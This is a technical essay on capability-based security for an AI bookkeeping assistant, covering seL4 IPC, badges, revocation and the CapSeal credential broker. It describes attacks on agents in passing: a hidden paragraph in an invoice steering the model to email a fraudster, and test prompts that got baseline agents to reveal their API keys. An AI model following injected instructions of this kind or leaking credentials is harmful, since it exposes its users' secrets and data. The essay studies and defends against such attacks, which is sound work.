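Many people have concluded that capabilities are merely access-control lists seen from the other side. The argument starts from a table with programs in the rows and resources in the columns:

| | Invoices | Contracts | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Read | | |
| Mail worker | | | Send |
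| Bookkeeper's editor | Read, write | Read, write | |

Each column of an access matrix is an access-control list, which a system stores with the resource. Each row is a list of capabilities, which a system stores with the program. The columns and the rows contain the same information, so the two approaches appear to differ only in where the system stores it.

Miller and colleagues reply that the table describes only one moment, while a system's security also depends on how the table can change. For example, the bookkeeper may want the file reader to have one more document. With access-control lists, someone who can edit the document's list adds the file reader, and the same power generally lets them add anyone else. With capabilities, a program that already has access to the document passes the file reader a capability for it, which it can do only if it also has a capability to send to the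 file reader.

References in access-control lists and capability systems also run in opposite directions. An access-control list refers to programs or users by name, so those names must be stable. In practice, this leads designers to use broad identities such as user accounts. An assistant that starts six short-lived file readers needs six rows in the table, and creating a user account for each would be awkward. In a capability system, each running program routinely gets its own row.

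Programs in a system with access-control lists also need separate names for resources, such as file paths, so they can name things they have no right to use. This matters most when one program acts for another, because the program can become a confused deputy, tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Miller and colleagues regard this separation of name and authority as unavoidable with access-control lists.

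After the USENIX Security conference rejected the paper, Miller (2003) invited others, in *Notice of New Thread*, to discuss "our failure to convince". In a follow-up, *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that earlier analyses considered only the arrangement of access rights, and so "proved" that capability systems could not enforce certain policies.

Jerry Leichter, whose criticisms Frantz quotes and answers, calls the paper good work but says it cheats a bit. He thinks it compares extended versions of the capability model with only a basic version of access-control lists. VMS, an older operating system, combined a file's own list with others for the process, the group and the whole system, so access could depend on which program was running. Leichter also says the paper chooses examples that favour capabilities and neglects cases where it is hard to determine who belongs to a group.

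Frantz answers that the paper extends nothing, because systems with the full capability model existed in the 1970s. He is right about the history, but Leichter's first objection still has some merit. Miller and colleagues call only one of the differences described here strictly unavoidable, the separation of names from authority. They say the others are how existing systems happen to work, and this has become less true since 2003. Landlock, for instance, restricts individual Linux processes.

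Access-control lists also remain better for finding out who can read the contracts, because an administrator only has to look at one list. In a capability system, the administrator has to search every domain's table and the records of any service that gives out access through badges. The Microkit's system description makes this search manageable when the set of domains is fixed, but it would be harder with an assistant that creates workers as it runs.

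### Using a gateway for remote services

A kernel capability can't cross a network. The mail provider's computer has its own kernel and its own tables, so index 3 from the bookkeeper's machine doesn't identify the same object there. The bookkeeper's kernel could send the whole table entry in a network packet, but the pointer in it refers to local memory, and the receiver couldn't verify that a kernel wrote the entry. To carry authority between machines, a system has to use bits that the receiver can check, usually a secret or a signature, which brings back the problem of bearer strings.

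A gateway can keep such strings away from the model, as Nono's proxy does. It holds the remote credential and lets local programs request only particular actions. On a microkernel, the mail worker would have a capability to the gateway's endpoint instead of the mail password. Heiser notes that a program can't tell what kind of object a capability refers to, so a designer can put a gateway where the worker expects the service and have it check each request before passing it on.

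CapSeal is a prototype of this idea for agents on an ordinary operating system. It handles web requests that need an API key and commands that run on other machines over SSH, a protocol for remote login. Jin and colleagues call the gateway a broker, and a web request passes through it as follows:

1. The agent opens a session with the broker over a local connection. The operating system tells the broker which process is at the other end, so the agent can't claim to be someone else.
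2. The agent asks for a capability and describes what it wants to do, for example to send POST requests to one path at one web address, with a body in a specified format. It refers to the API key only by name.
3. The broker compares this with its policy and grants the capability, refuses it or demands further approval. If it grants the capability, it returns a handle, which is a reference to the permission it has recorded.
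4. To use the capability, the agent sends the handle with its request, a sequence number, a random number that it uses once, and the time.
5. The broker checks that the session is active, the handle is valid, the request isn't a repeat and the agent hasn't exceeded its number of calls. It also compares the address and content with what it approved.
6. If everything matches, the broker adds the API key and sends the request. It removes credentials from the response before it returns the rest to the agent, and makes an entry in a log designed to reveal tampering.

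For SSH, the broker runs the command itself. It limits the command, its arguments and the amount of output, and checks the remote machine's cryptographic key so that an impostor can't receive the connection.

An attacker elsewhere who reads a printed CapSeal handle can't use it, because the broker accepts the handle only in the session and over the connection for which it was issued. The handle resembles a seL4 capability index more than an API key, although the broker has to do the checking that the kernel does on seL4. A gateway on seL4 could identify its client by the badge on each message instead of asking the operating system about the client's process.

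Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent its credentials directly. For both web requests and SSH, they tried a legitimate task, a prompt that asked the agent to reveal the secret, and a prompt that asked it to use the secret outside the permitted scope. The results were:

| | Baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key revealed | 100% | 0% |
| SSH secret revealed | 0% | 0% |
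| Unauthorised use, web or SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row shows a security benefit, and it follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't print a key it never had. The zeros for unauthorised use are weak evidence that CapSeal's checks work, because the attacks also failed against systems without them. The reported confidence interval, 0 to 3.7%, is what one would expect from about 100 trials. The prompts were also fixed, so these trials don't show how well the broker would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

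CapSeal added little delay. In a separate test with 500 measurements for each protocol, it added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request that took 0.160 milliseconds without it, and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command that took 7.47. The web servers and SSH targets were local, and these delays would be even less noticeable alongside the time taken by a real remote service or a model's response.

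The broker can't prevent an agent from misusing a request that the policy allows. In the invoice task, it could require that the mail go to the accountant, but if the format allows free text in the message, the agent could still include the text of a contract. Jin and colleagues exclude attackers who control the local administrator account or the kernel. They describe running the broker in a hardware-protected environment, which would make it harder for a compromised operating system to read the broker's memory, but their prototype doesn't include hardware-backed storage of the secrets.

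The broker is also an attractive target because it holds all the secrets. On a microkernel, a designer could use a separate gateway domain for each remote account. An attacker who exploited a bug in the code that handles the mail provider's responses might then get the mail password, but would still have no capability to the memory that holds the bank's API key.

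## Communication through the kernel

A mail gateway in its own domain is useful only if the mail worker can still request that it send mail. On seL4, the kernel carries the request and the reply. This is usually called inter-process communication (IPC), but Heiser recommends avoiding the term because it leads to misconceptions and then to poor designs. He prefers "protected procedure call". In a protected procedure call, a program passes arguments to a function, waits, and gets a result, as in an ordinary procedure call, but the function is in another domain.

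A client's call to a server is protected because the client needs a capability to make it and can enter the server only at a point that the server exports. Hostile code inside a program can jump past the checks at the start of a function. A client of a seL4 server can't skip checks this way, because it can only deliver a message to a thread that is ready to receive one.

### One call, from request to reply

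Suppose the file-reading worker asks the file service for the next invoice, using the endpoint capability in slot 3 of its table. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 manual 15.0.0*, a call works like this:

1. The worker prepares its message. A header gives the length, the number of attached capabilities and a label, which might mean "read the next file". The first few words of the message travel in processor registers. The rest go in a small region of the worker's memory, the IPC buffer.
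2. The kernel finds the capability in slot 3 and checks that it permits sending.
3. If the file service is waiting at the endpoint, the exchange happens at once. If it is busy, the worker's thread joins a queue there.
4. The kernel copies the message to the file service and puts the capability's badge, 41, in a register.
5. The kernel gives the file service a reply capability, which is the right to send one answer to this caller, and blocks the worker's thread.
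6. The processor switches to the file service's page table and runs its code.
7. The file service does the work and invokes the reply capability. The kernel delivers the answer, cancels the capability and lets the worker continue.

The queue in step 3 holds threads, not messages. The kernel never stores messages for later delivery, so a client can't fill the kernel's memory with them.

With the reply capability, the file service doesn't need a permanent right to contact each of its clients. The service can answer each request only once and can't send the worker anything unprompted. Replying never blocks the file service, because the caller must already be waiting, so a malicious client can't hang the service by failing to collect its answer. The answer is also guaranteed to come from the thread that received the worker's request.

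Designers can easily overlook that the kernel creates a reply capability only if the worker's endpoint capability includes the right to pass one on. Without that right, the kernel still delivers the request but then suspends the worker.

### Why the badge identifies the client

The tool orchestrator might have two clients. The planning service, with badge 7, may request tool calls, and a maintenance program, with badge 8, may also delete old files. An attacker who controls the planning service could send a deletion request that begins "Sender: maintenance program".

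The kernel copies those words without interpreting them, so the orchestrator receives the false name as the attacker wrote it. It also receives the badge, 7, which the kernel took from the table entry that the planning service invoked. The attacker can choose every word of the message but can't edit the table. If the orchestrator bases its decision on the badge, it refuses the request.

This only works if the designer distributes badges carefully. A new endpoint capability has no badge, and its holder can make copies with any badge, so no client should get the original. Two clients with the same badge look identical to the server. A badge identifies a capability rather than a program, so if the planning service could pass its capability to another domain, that domain's messages would also arrive with badge 7.

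The badge also doesn't show who originated a request. If the grey paragraph in the invoice leads the model to propose an email to the fraudster, and the planning service forwards the proposal, the message arrives with badge 7, which correctly identifies the planning service as the sender.

### Notifications and shared memory

Calls suit short questions that need an answer. seL4 offers two other ways for domains to communicate:

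| | Call | Notification | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes | A short message and an answer | A set of flags | Any data that fits |
| Does the sender wait? | Yes, for the answer | No | No |
| What the kernel does | Checks and carries each message | Checks and records each signal | Checks the right to map the memory, then takes no part |
| Possible use | Requesting a tool call | Announcing that output is ready | Holding a prompt or an invoice |

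A notification is a kernel object that contains one machine word of flags. The badge on the sender's capability determines which flags a signal sets. If the inference service signals with badge 1 and a timer signals with badge 4, the planning service reads 5, which shows that both have signaled. The kernel clears the word when the planning service reads it. If the inference service signals three times before then, the planning service still reads 1, so a notification can show that something needs attention but can't count events. A designer can also bind a notification to a thread, which lets the thread wait for messages and signals at the same time.

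seL4 also allows one-way messages, and the sender gets no confirmation that they arrived. The seL4 Foundation calls this a feature. If the kernel reported whether the receiver had accepted a message, the receiver could accept some and ignore others, and so send information back through a channel that was supposed to run one way. (It might still manage this through timing, which needs separate defences.) For ordinary requests, the Foundation recommends calls.

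### What the kernel checks

Domains that share memory can exchange data without going through the kernel. The kernel controls whether two domains may share a page and whether each can write to it. After that, they communicate without system calls, and the kernel does not inspect or limit what they write. To find which domains can communicate, a reviewer therefore has to check shared mappings as well as endpoints.

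For messages, the kernel enforces only the rights on each endpoint capability: the rights to send, to receive and to pass on other capabilities. seL4 calls the last of these Grant. If a sender without Grant attaches a capability to a message, the message arrives without the capability.

Everything else is content, and the kernel doesn't check whether the label makes sense, the invoice total is right, or a request is a good idea. "Send the total to the accountant" and "send the contracts to this other address" are equally valid messages if they come through the same capability. The receiver also has to handle malformed messages, since any domain that can send requests to the orchestrator could exploit a bug in how it reads them.

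### Long prompts and documents

IPC handles only small amounts of data. The seL4 Foundation puts the maximum message size at a few hundred bytes, depending on the processor, and recommends keeping messages to a few dozen bytes. A prompt of 10,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, is about 40,000 bytes and would need at least a hundred messages. It makes more sense for the planning service to write the prompt to a shared buffer and send the inference service a short message with the prompt's position and length. The inference service can map the buffer read-only.

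Shared memory avoids copying, but the sender can change the data after another service has checked it. Suppose the planning service writes a draft email, including the address, to a buffer that the orchestrator and the mail worker can both read. The orchestrator sees the accountant's address and tells the mail worker to send the email. If the fraudster controls the planning service, that service can overwrite the address before the mail worker reads it. The mail worker then sends the email to the fraudster, even though it and the orchestrator both worked correctly.

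Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use bug, and it can also occur within a single component. A parser might read a length from the buffer to check that it is small enough, then read it again when it copies the data. If the sender changes the length in between, the parser copies too much.

One remedy is for the orchestrator to copy the draft into memory that the planning service can't write to, check the copy, and give the mail worker access only to that copy. Checking the original and then copying it leaves the same gap. Copying the 40,000-byte prompt would take about 4 microseconds at an assumed 10 gigabytes per second, so copying first is the sensible default for most text.

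For much larger documents, withdrawing write access before the check may be more efficient. A trusted program removes the planning service's writable mapping, along with any capability that would let the service create another. The program must also ensure that no processor core is still using a cached copy of the old mapping. The orchestrator can then check the document in place. This protection fails if the planning service has kept a writable capability to the same memory or controls a device that can write there.

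A designer can also avoid some of the problem by putting short, important fields, such as the address, in the message itself. The kernel then gives the orchestrator its own copy of the address, which the orchestrator can pass to the mail worker. The email body could stay in shared memory, but if the orchestrator also screens it for confidential text, the body needs one of the other remedies.

The seL4 Foundation describes another arrangement, in which a trusted server reads from the sender's buffer and writes to the receiver's. The sender and receiver then share no memory, but the system has one more trusted component.

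A service changing data while another service reads it matters only where a decision depends on a check of that data. If the planning service changes a prompt while the inference service is reading it, the model may get nonsense, but the planning service could have sent nonsense in the first place.

### Servers that never reply and clients that flood

An seL4 call has no time limit. If the file service loops forever, or an attacker who controls it withholds the reply, the client stays blocked. The manual describes calling as "an inherently trusted operation" for this reason.

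The planning service shouldn't make a blocking call to a worker that parses untrusted files. It can put the request in a shared buffer, signal the worker, and wait for a notification that either the worker or a timer can set. If the timer sets it first, the planning service can give up on the file and ask a supervisor to restart the worker. Calls from the worker to the planning service are less risky, since the worker already has to trust the planning service for its instructions.

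A client can flood a server with calls even though each call blocks the calling thread. A domain with one thread can have only one call outstanding, but it can make another as soon as it gets the answer. If the server spends its own processor time on each request, it may have none left for other clients.

seL4's answer is the passive server, a server with no processor time of its own. When a client calls it, the kernel lends it the client's scheduling context, the kernel object that holds a budget of processor time, and returns this when the server replies. The invoice parser's budget of 1,000 microseconds in every 10,000 therefore also covers the work that passive servers do for it.

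The parser could still delay other clients by calling the server just before its budget runs out. The server would stop halfway through the request, and the other clients would wait about 9 milliseconds for the parser's next budget. To prevent this, a designer can give the server a timeout handler. When the server tries to run with no budget left, the kernel sends a message to the handler, which can return an error to the parser and reset the server for the next client. The kernel can also cancel all queued messages that carry a particular badge, which helps clear out a misbehaving client with many threads.

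These budgets cover only processor time. A client can use a lot of accelerator time by sending the inference service a single short message that asks for a very long output. The service has to limit accelerator use itself, for example by counting tokens for each badge.

### What a crossing costs

Dividing an assistant into domains adds messages that a single program wouldn't need, so it is reasonable to worry about speed. The seL4 Foundation's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results dated 1 December 2026, gives the number of processor cycles for a call and a reply between two address spaces on the same core. These are the results for the MCS configuration, which is the one that provides scheduling contexts. The last column converts the cycles into time:

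| Processor | Clock speed | Call (cycles) | Reply (cycles) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A9 | 1.0 GHz | 352 | 390 | 0.74 µs |
| Arm Cortex-A57 | 1.9 GHz | 434 | 450 | 0.47 µs |
| Intel i7-4770 (Haswell) | 3.4 GHz | 793 | 666 | 0.43 µs |
| Intel i7-6700 (Skylake) | 3.4 GHz | 767 | 660 | 0.42 µs |
| SiFive U54 (RISC-V) | 1.5 GHz | 737 | 813 | 1.03 µs |

The Skylake figures exclude the protection against Meltdown, a processor flaw that lets programs read kernel memory. Notifications are slower than calls, at 1,066 cycles on the same chip.

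These numbers can vary even on one processor. An earlier edition of the seL4 Foundation's table lists 382 cycles for a call and 408 for a reply on the same Skylake chip, so another factor, perhaps the compiler or the benchmark's settings, can nearly double the result.

The Foundation also says it has seen no other microkernel come within a factor of two of seL4's speed. The makers of L4Re, which is based on a related microkernel, list 384 cycles for a message between address spaces on an Arm Cortex-A76. That processor is much newer than those in seL4's table, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the L4Re result makes claims of a large gap hard to accept without a test on the same machine.

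### A calculation: ten crossings and one token

Suppose that one step of the invoice task involves five calls and five replies, or ten crossings between domains, on the Skylake chip, and that the model generates 50 tokens per second. Real generation rates vary a lot with the model and the hardware.

- Ten crossings take 5 × (767 + 660) = 7,135 cycles.
- At 3.4 billion cycles per second, that is about 2.1 microseconds.
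- One token takes 1 ÷ 50 of a second, or 20,000 microseconds.
- The crossings therefore take about 0.01% of the time needed for one token.

The calculation leaves out the servers' own work and the slowdown after a switch while the processor reloads its caches. If these effects made each crossing take ten times as long, the share would be 0.1%. If a very fast model also generated 1,000 tokens per second, the share would be about 2%. A step usually involves many tokens, so the share of the whole step would be much smaller.

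The time taken by crossings starts to matter when a program makes huge numbers of tiny requests. Requesting a 1 MiB invoice one byte at a time would take the worker about a million calls, which would last 0.44 seconds on the Skylake chip. Requesting 4 KiB at a time would take 256 calls, lasting about 0.1 milliseconds in total. Network traffic, databases and software builds can have the same problem, and the usual solution is to transfer data in batches through shared memory.

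Some researchers try to make the crossings themselves faster. *safeL4* (2026) describes a microkernel that keeps its domains in a single address space and relies on a safe programming language to separate them. Its calls between domains were 7.8 to 22.3 times faster than seL4's because the processor didn't have to change mode or address space. But the compiler becomes part of the trusted computing base, as with other language sandboxes, and the design would save at most 2 microseconds per step in the invoice task.

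### Several cores

The benchmarks measure calls on a single core. The multicore seL4 kernel uses one big lock, which allows only one core at a time to work on the kernel's shared data. In a poster abstract for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit, Guangtao Zhu reports that this design can add around 50% overhead to critical seL4 operations. The lock's effect is noticeable partly because seL4's system calls are so short.

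Even if the full 50% applied to every crossing in the calculation, ten crossings would take only about 3 microseconds. The lock would matter more on a server where many agents make system calls at once from many cores.

Zhu proposes a multikernel, which runs a separate kernel on each core and needs no lock inside the kernel. He reports that it scales better and that system calls take about as long as on a single core. But it would change how developers move threads between cores and manage memory, so it isn't a simple replacement.

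Calls from one core to another are possible, but the Barkhausen Institut's slides discourage them. Passive servers often make such calls unnecessary, because they move to the core of whichever client has lent them processor time.

### The cost of memory for new domains

Creating domains may slow an assistant down more than communication between them does. seL4 leaves memory management to user programs. To get a page of memory, a program has to find a suitable block of unused memory and make a system call that turns part of it into a page.

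In *CapBuddy*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how long seL4's standard library takes to allocate a page of memory on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. The library's allocator repeatedly halves a block until it reaches the right size. In the worst case they describe, getting a 4 KB page from a 4 MB block takes ten system calls to split the block and one more to create the page. Each call took 1,396 cycles on average, compared with 137 for a split in Linux. Finding an empty slot for a new capability took another 568 cycles. Altogether, allocating one page took between 15,111 and 23,176 cycles.

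Lu and colleagues attribute most of this to the library's design, and their replacement allocator, CapBuddy, supports that view. It creates pages in batches before programs need them. Most requests then only change the allocator's own records, although the program must still ask the kernel to map the page. The fastest version allocated pages 20 times faster than the standard library on average, without any change to the kernel.

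The gain is smaller when mapping is included, but still large. Allocating and mapping 16 MB took 51 ms with the standard library, 16 ms on Linux and 7.7 ms with CapBuddy. Loading a program, which also involves other work, became about a third faster.

CapBuddy's weakness is its slowest requests. Preparing a new batch of pages usually took about 92,000 cycles, but the slowest took 315 million, almost a quarter of a second on that machine. Programs had to wait for a new batch only when the supply of ready pages was empty, which happened in fewer than 0.07% of requests even with 16 clients making them at once. Some requests were slow even when pages were available, because one core had to wait while another held the kernel's big lock.

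A system with a fixed set of domains can allocate its memory at startup. An assistant that creates a new file reader for every task has to allocate memory each time, and 51 milliseconds is already longer than the 20 milliseconds assumed for a token in the calculation. The assistant could instead use the pool of spare workers described earlier or an allocator like CapBuddy.

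## Granting, narrowing and withdrawing authority

A file reader that the assistant has just created has memory and a thread, but no authority to open invoices. Another program has to grant that authority, limit it to what the job needs, and withdraw it afterwards.

### Where capabilities come from

All authority on a seL4 system starts with one program. At startup, the kernel sets aside its own memory, creates a single user thread, and gives that thread capabilities to all the remaining memory, plus a few others needed to set up the system (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026, *seL4 Reference Manual*).

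A domain with a capability to unused memory can have the kernel turn part of that memory into a new object, such as an endpoint. The domain then gets a capability with full rights to the object. A worker with no capability to unused memory can't create objects.

A domain can also get a capability from another program. A supervisor that has a capability to the file reader's table can copy a capability into one of its slots. Otherwise the sender passes the capability in a message, which requires the Grant right on the endpoint capability it uses. The sender keeps its own copy. The receiver chooses one slot for incoming capabilities, so a sender can't fill the receiver's table.

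Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, compare these rules with the take-grant model, a standard way to analyse how access rights spread. In that model, a program can have a right to take capabilities from another. seL4 has no such right, so capabilities spread only when a program with the authority to grant them does so. Miller and Shapiro sum up the consequence for capability systems in general as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of capabilities connects the invoice parser to the mail gateway, and no outside program has access to both, the parser can never get a capability to the gateway. Elkaduwe and colleagues prove a similar result for a model of seL4, using a machine-checked proof.

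### Narrowing access to one folder

Attenuation means making a weaker capability from a stronger one. Suppose the bookkeeper has 1,000 documents, 12 of them invoices. Permission to read and write every document covers 2,000 combinations of an action and a document, but the file reader needs only the 12 that involve reading an invoice.

How far a designer can narrow a program's authority depends partly on how the program receives its inputs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs the authority to open any file the user might name. With "cat", the shell can open both files and pass the command two file descriptors. Unix still gives "cat" all of the user's authority, but "cat" needs only the two descriptors to copy the file.

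The seL4 kernel can do some of the narrowing for the invoice task. A program that copies a capability can give the copy fewer rights. If it asks for more rights than the original has, the kernel silently gives the copy only the original's rights. Copying with fewer rights is enough to turn read-write access to a page of memory into read-only access.

Removing rights from a capability isn't enough to restrict access to a folder, because the kernel has no concept of files. On an endpoint, seL4's Write right is permission to send messages, so removing it would stop the file reader from requesting any document. The file service therefore has to enforce the limit, using badges. Suppose the supervisor created the service's endpoint and holds the original capability, which has no badge. The supervisor also holds a capability with badge 1, which the file service associates with reading and writing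 every document.

1. The supervisor uses badge 1 to ask the file service to register badge 41 for reading the invoice folder.
2. The file service checks that badge 1 already covers this access and records the new entry. Without this check, a client could register a badge with more authority than its own.
3. The supervisor makes a capability with badge 41 from the unbadged original and keeps it.
4. It puts a copy in the file reader's table, with only the rights needed to send requests and get replies.
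5. If the file reader asks to change an invoice or open a contract, the kernel delivers the request with badge 41 and the file service refuses it.

The file reader can't use the same method to give the parser access to just one invoice, because nobody can change a badge once it is set. The file reader would have to ask the supervisor for a new one. Other capability systems have similar limits. In *Capabilities in production systems* (2025), a mailing-list exchange, Alan Karp complains that Google Docs links, his own past example of capabilities, don't properly support passing on weaker access. Jonathan Shapiro replies that such support doesn't seem to him an intrinsic requirement for a capability system.

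The supervisor also can't weaken a capability that the file reader already has, because seL4 capabilities are immutable, as Elkaduwe and colleagues explain. It has to remove the capability and supply a weaker one. The file service can change access more quickly by editing its entry for badge 41, which affects every holder at once.

### Boebert's objection

In W. E. Boebert's attack, discussed earlier in connection with CHERI, one program leaves a capability in shared memory for another to pick up. His 1984 argument made the broader claim that no unmodified capability machine, meaning one that controls access to storage through capabilities alone, could keep secrets at a high security level from reaching a lower one.

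Military systems express this goal as two rules. A program may read only at or below its own level, and it may write only at or above it. Miller and colleagues reconstruct Boebert's example with two programs, Alice and Bob, and two areas of memory. Following the rules gives them these capabilities:

| | Low memory | High memory |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (low level) | Read, write | Write |
| Bob (high level) | Read | Read, write |

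Alice can store her capability to write to low memory in low memory, where Bob is allowed to read it. Bob can then use it to copy a secret from high memory to low memory, and every step is legal.

Miller and colleagues reply with the separate controls on data and capabilities described earlier. Alice and Bob can still read and write data as in the table, but neither can move a capability between levels. This system still meets Boebert's definition of an unmodified capability machine. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof that systems with such controls can enforce the rule about writing that Bob broke.

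seL4 has such controls too, but Boebert's argument still applies to API keys and other secret strings. An assistant that puts a bearer token in a prompt has to assume that the token can go wherever the model's text goes, since no kernel can tell the token from the rest of the text.

### Withdrawing a capability on seL4

To withdraw authority, the kernel has to know which capabilities came from which. seL4 records this in a capability derivation tree. Suppose the file reader has passed a copy of its capability to the invoice parser, and the bookkeeper's editor has a capability with badge 42. The relevant part of the tree looks like this, with each holder in brackets:

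```
Unused memory (supervisor)
└── Endpoint, no badge (supervisor)
    ├── Endpoint, receive only (file service)
    ├── Endpoint, badge 1 (supervisor)
    ├── Endpoint, badge 41 (supervisor)
    │   ├── Copy (file reader)
    │   └── Copy (invoice parser)
    └── Endpoint, badge 42 (supervisor)
        └── Copy (bookkeeper's editor)
```

Revoking a capability deletes everything below it in the tree, whichever domain's table it is in, but not the capability itself:

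| The supervisor revokes | What disappears | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Badge 41 | The file reader's and parser's copies | Everything else, including the supervisor's own capability with badge 41 |
| The endpoint with no badge | Every badged capability and copy, and the file service's ability to receive requests | The supervisor's capabilities to the endpoint and the memory |
| The memory | The endpoint and every capability to it | The capability to the memory, which the supervisor can reuse |

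Although the parser got its copy from the file reader, that copy is beside the file reader's copy rather than below it, so the file reader can't revoke it. A developer pointed out this limitation in a mailing-list question, *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, about an early version of seL4. The 2026 manual describes the same rule.

*A Principled Approach To Kernel Memory Management* (Elkaduwe, 2010) describes a more flexible design. A program could choose whether to place a copy of a capability below the original or beside it, in a tree of up to 128 levels. The kernel stored the tree as a list that recorded each capability's depth. A capability's descendants were the entries between it and the next one at the same depth or higher in the tree.

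Deleting a capability is different from revoking it. If the supervisor only deletes the file reader's copy, the parser keeps its own. The parser also keeps its copy if the supervisor destroys the file reader, because the kernel then deletes only the capabilities in the file reader's table. Elkaduwe and colleagues note that a supervisor can remove all of a subsystem's authority in one operation by revoking the memory from which it built the subsystem. To clean up fully after the invoice task, the supervisor should also revoke badge 41, in case a copy has reached a domain outside that subsystem.

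A revocation can stop partway if it destroys the thread that requested it or the slot holding the revoked capability. Grosvenor and Walker advise designing the system so that neither can happen. For instance, the supervisor's thread and table shouldn't come from memory that it may need to revoke.

### Forwarders

The file reader can still give the parser temporary access by using an intermediary, a method David Redell described in 1974. The file reader keeps its capability to the file service and gives the parser a capability to a forwarder, a small program that passes each request to the file service and returns the answer. The file reader also keeps a separate capability that it can use to stop the forwarder. After the forwarder stops, the parser still has its capability, but neither that capability nor any copies the parser gave away provide access to the file service.

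Miller and colleagues use Redell's method to rebut the claim that capability systems can't revoke access. They concede that only the holder can remove a capability in the systems they discuss, but the forwarder in Redell's method makes removal unnecessary. In 2015, Peter Gutmann of the University of Auckland criticized their approach for using carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions that may not work in practice. That criticism is hard to sustain for revocation, since CAP-III implemented Redell's method.

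On seL4, a forwarder in its own domain would add a call and a reply to each request, which would take about 0.4 microseconds on the Skylake chip in the earlier calculation. Long chains of forwarders would add more. Miller and colleagues report that two older capability systems, KeyKOS and EROS, reduced the overhead of such chains by caching where they led.

If the file service replies with a capability for a page of memory and the forwarder passes it on, the parser can keep using that page after the forwarder stops. The forwarder therefore has to withhold such capabilities or arrange a way to revoke them. It can also read and alter everything that passes through it, so it belongs to the trusted computing base for those documents.

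### Expiry dates on signed tokens

The derivation tree covers only one machine. For a remote service, the assistant's gateway may hold a signed token with an expiry date. The service checks the signature and date on each request without needing to contact the issuer. If the token is a macaroon, its holder can add an expiry date as a further restriction before passing it on.

In *Comparing capability systems* (2026), Karp explains that the holder of a random token, which has no readable structure, delegates weaker access by exchanging the token for another one. The issuer has to take part in that exchange, whereas the holder of a macaroon can delegate weaker access alone.

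Expiry withdraws authority automatically, even if the supervisor has crashed, but only at the deadline. A thief who copies a five-minute token after one minute has four minutes to use it. A shorter lifetime reduces this window but requires more frequent renewals, and a slow task may lose access halfway through. To cancel a token early, the service has to check each request against a list of cancelled tokens, which gives up much of the convenience of signed tokens.

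seL4 capabilities have no expiry date. A supervisor can get a similar effect by setting a timer and revoking the capability when it goes off, provided the supervisor is still running.

### Withdrawal during a tool call

If the bookkeeper cancels the invoice task while the file reader and the parser are both waiting for documents, the effect of revoking badge 41 depends on how far each request has got.

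Revoking a capability doesn't remove a request that may already be in the endpoint's queue, because the kernel checked the capability when the call began. The supervisor has to make a separate system call to cancel all waiting messages with badge 41. It should revoke the badge first, or a client could add another request just after the cancellation. The supervisor's own capability with badge 41 must also have full rights to the endpoint, or the kernel will refuse to cancel the messages.

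The kernel is stricter about capabilities attached to a waiting message. It looks them up again at delivery, so any that the supervisor has revoked in the meantime don't arrive.

If the file service has already accepted the request, it has a reply capability that doesn't depend on the endpoint, so the answer would arrive even if the supervisor destroyed the endpoint. The supervisor can prevent this by suspending the thread that made the call, which causes the kernel to destroy the reply capability. The file service may still finish the work, but it can no longer deliver the result.

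Revoking a tool's permission can't undo what the tool has already done in the outside world, such as sending an email that the mail provider has accepted. So a gateway should check that the permission is still valid immediately before it sends anything, not only when a request arrives. The bookkeeper's screen should also distinguish "cancelled before sending" from "cancelled, but the email may have gone".

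### Data already read and authority passed on

Revocation stops future reads but can't remove an invoice from the memory of a program that has already read it. The supervisor can destroy the file reader and revoke its memory, and the kernel will clear that memory before anyone creates new objects in it. But the text may also be in the planning service's record of the task and in the prompt it sent to the model. The safest time to limit access is therefore before the first read. If the file reader opened a contract by mistake, cutting off its ways of sending data would help more than revoking its access to the contract.

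A similar problem arises when a worker shares its authority. The supervisor can stop the file reader from passing its capability to the parser by withholding the Grant right on every channel between them. SaltyOS, a small kernel project, has a general rule that the holder of a badged capability can use it but can't derive another from it.

However, the file reader can still read invoices and send the text to the parser. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is direct access to an object, from authority, which includes anything a program can achieve through others. Without Grant, the parser doesn't get permission to read the folder, but it still has the authority if the file reader cooperates. Preventing this would require removing every channel, direct or indirect, through which the file reader can send data to the parser, and the invoice task needs such a channel. Revoking badge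 41 at least ends the arrangement, because the file reader then has nothing new to send.

### Permission for exactly one email

The bookkeeper asked for one email to the accountant. A seL4 capability can't express this, because the right to send messages to the mail gateway has no limit on their number and the kernel doesn't know which messages lead to emails. The gateway has to keep count. It might record that badge 57 permits mail to the accountant and has one use left. When a request arrives, the gateway does the following:

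1. It checks that the accountant is the only recipient, including any copies.
2. It checks that the count is at least one.
3. It reduces the count to zero and saves the new value to disk.
4. It sends the email and reports the result.

The gateway must handle steps 2 and 3 as a unit. If it processed two requests at once, it could read a count of one for both and send both emails. Every copy of the capability has badge 57 and draws on the same count, so sharing it doesn't create extra uses, but another holder could send the one permitted email before the mail worker does.

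The kernel has one right that works only once, the reply capability. A designer could use it by having the gateway call the mail worker and treating the worker's reply as the email. The kernel would guarantee at most one reply to each call. But a counter is simpler, because with this design the gateway would still have to check the address and decide how many calls to make, and it could wait forever for a worker that never replied.

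Even a correct counter can't guarantee exactly one email. If the gateway crashes between steps 3 and 4, the count is zero but no email has gone out. If it instead reduced the count after sending, a crash between the two steps could lead to a second email after the restart. For a payment or a message to a client, it is usually better to risk sending nothing and have the bookkeeper check. A mail provider that recognises repeated requests would solve most of the problem, because the gateway could label the email with a unique number and safely try again.

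## Dividing planning, inference and tool use

The mail gateway can limit the assistant to one email only if the rest of the assistant has no other way to send mail, so the designer has to decide which code goes into which domain. Each boundary between domains adds a message format, and the code that reads the messages can have bugs of its own. A boundary is still worth adding when the programs on its two sides read material from different people or need different authority.

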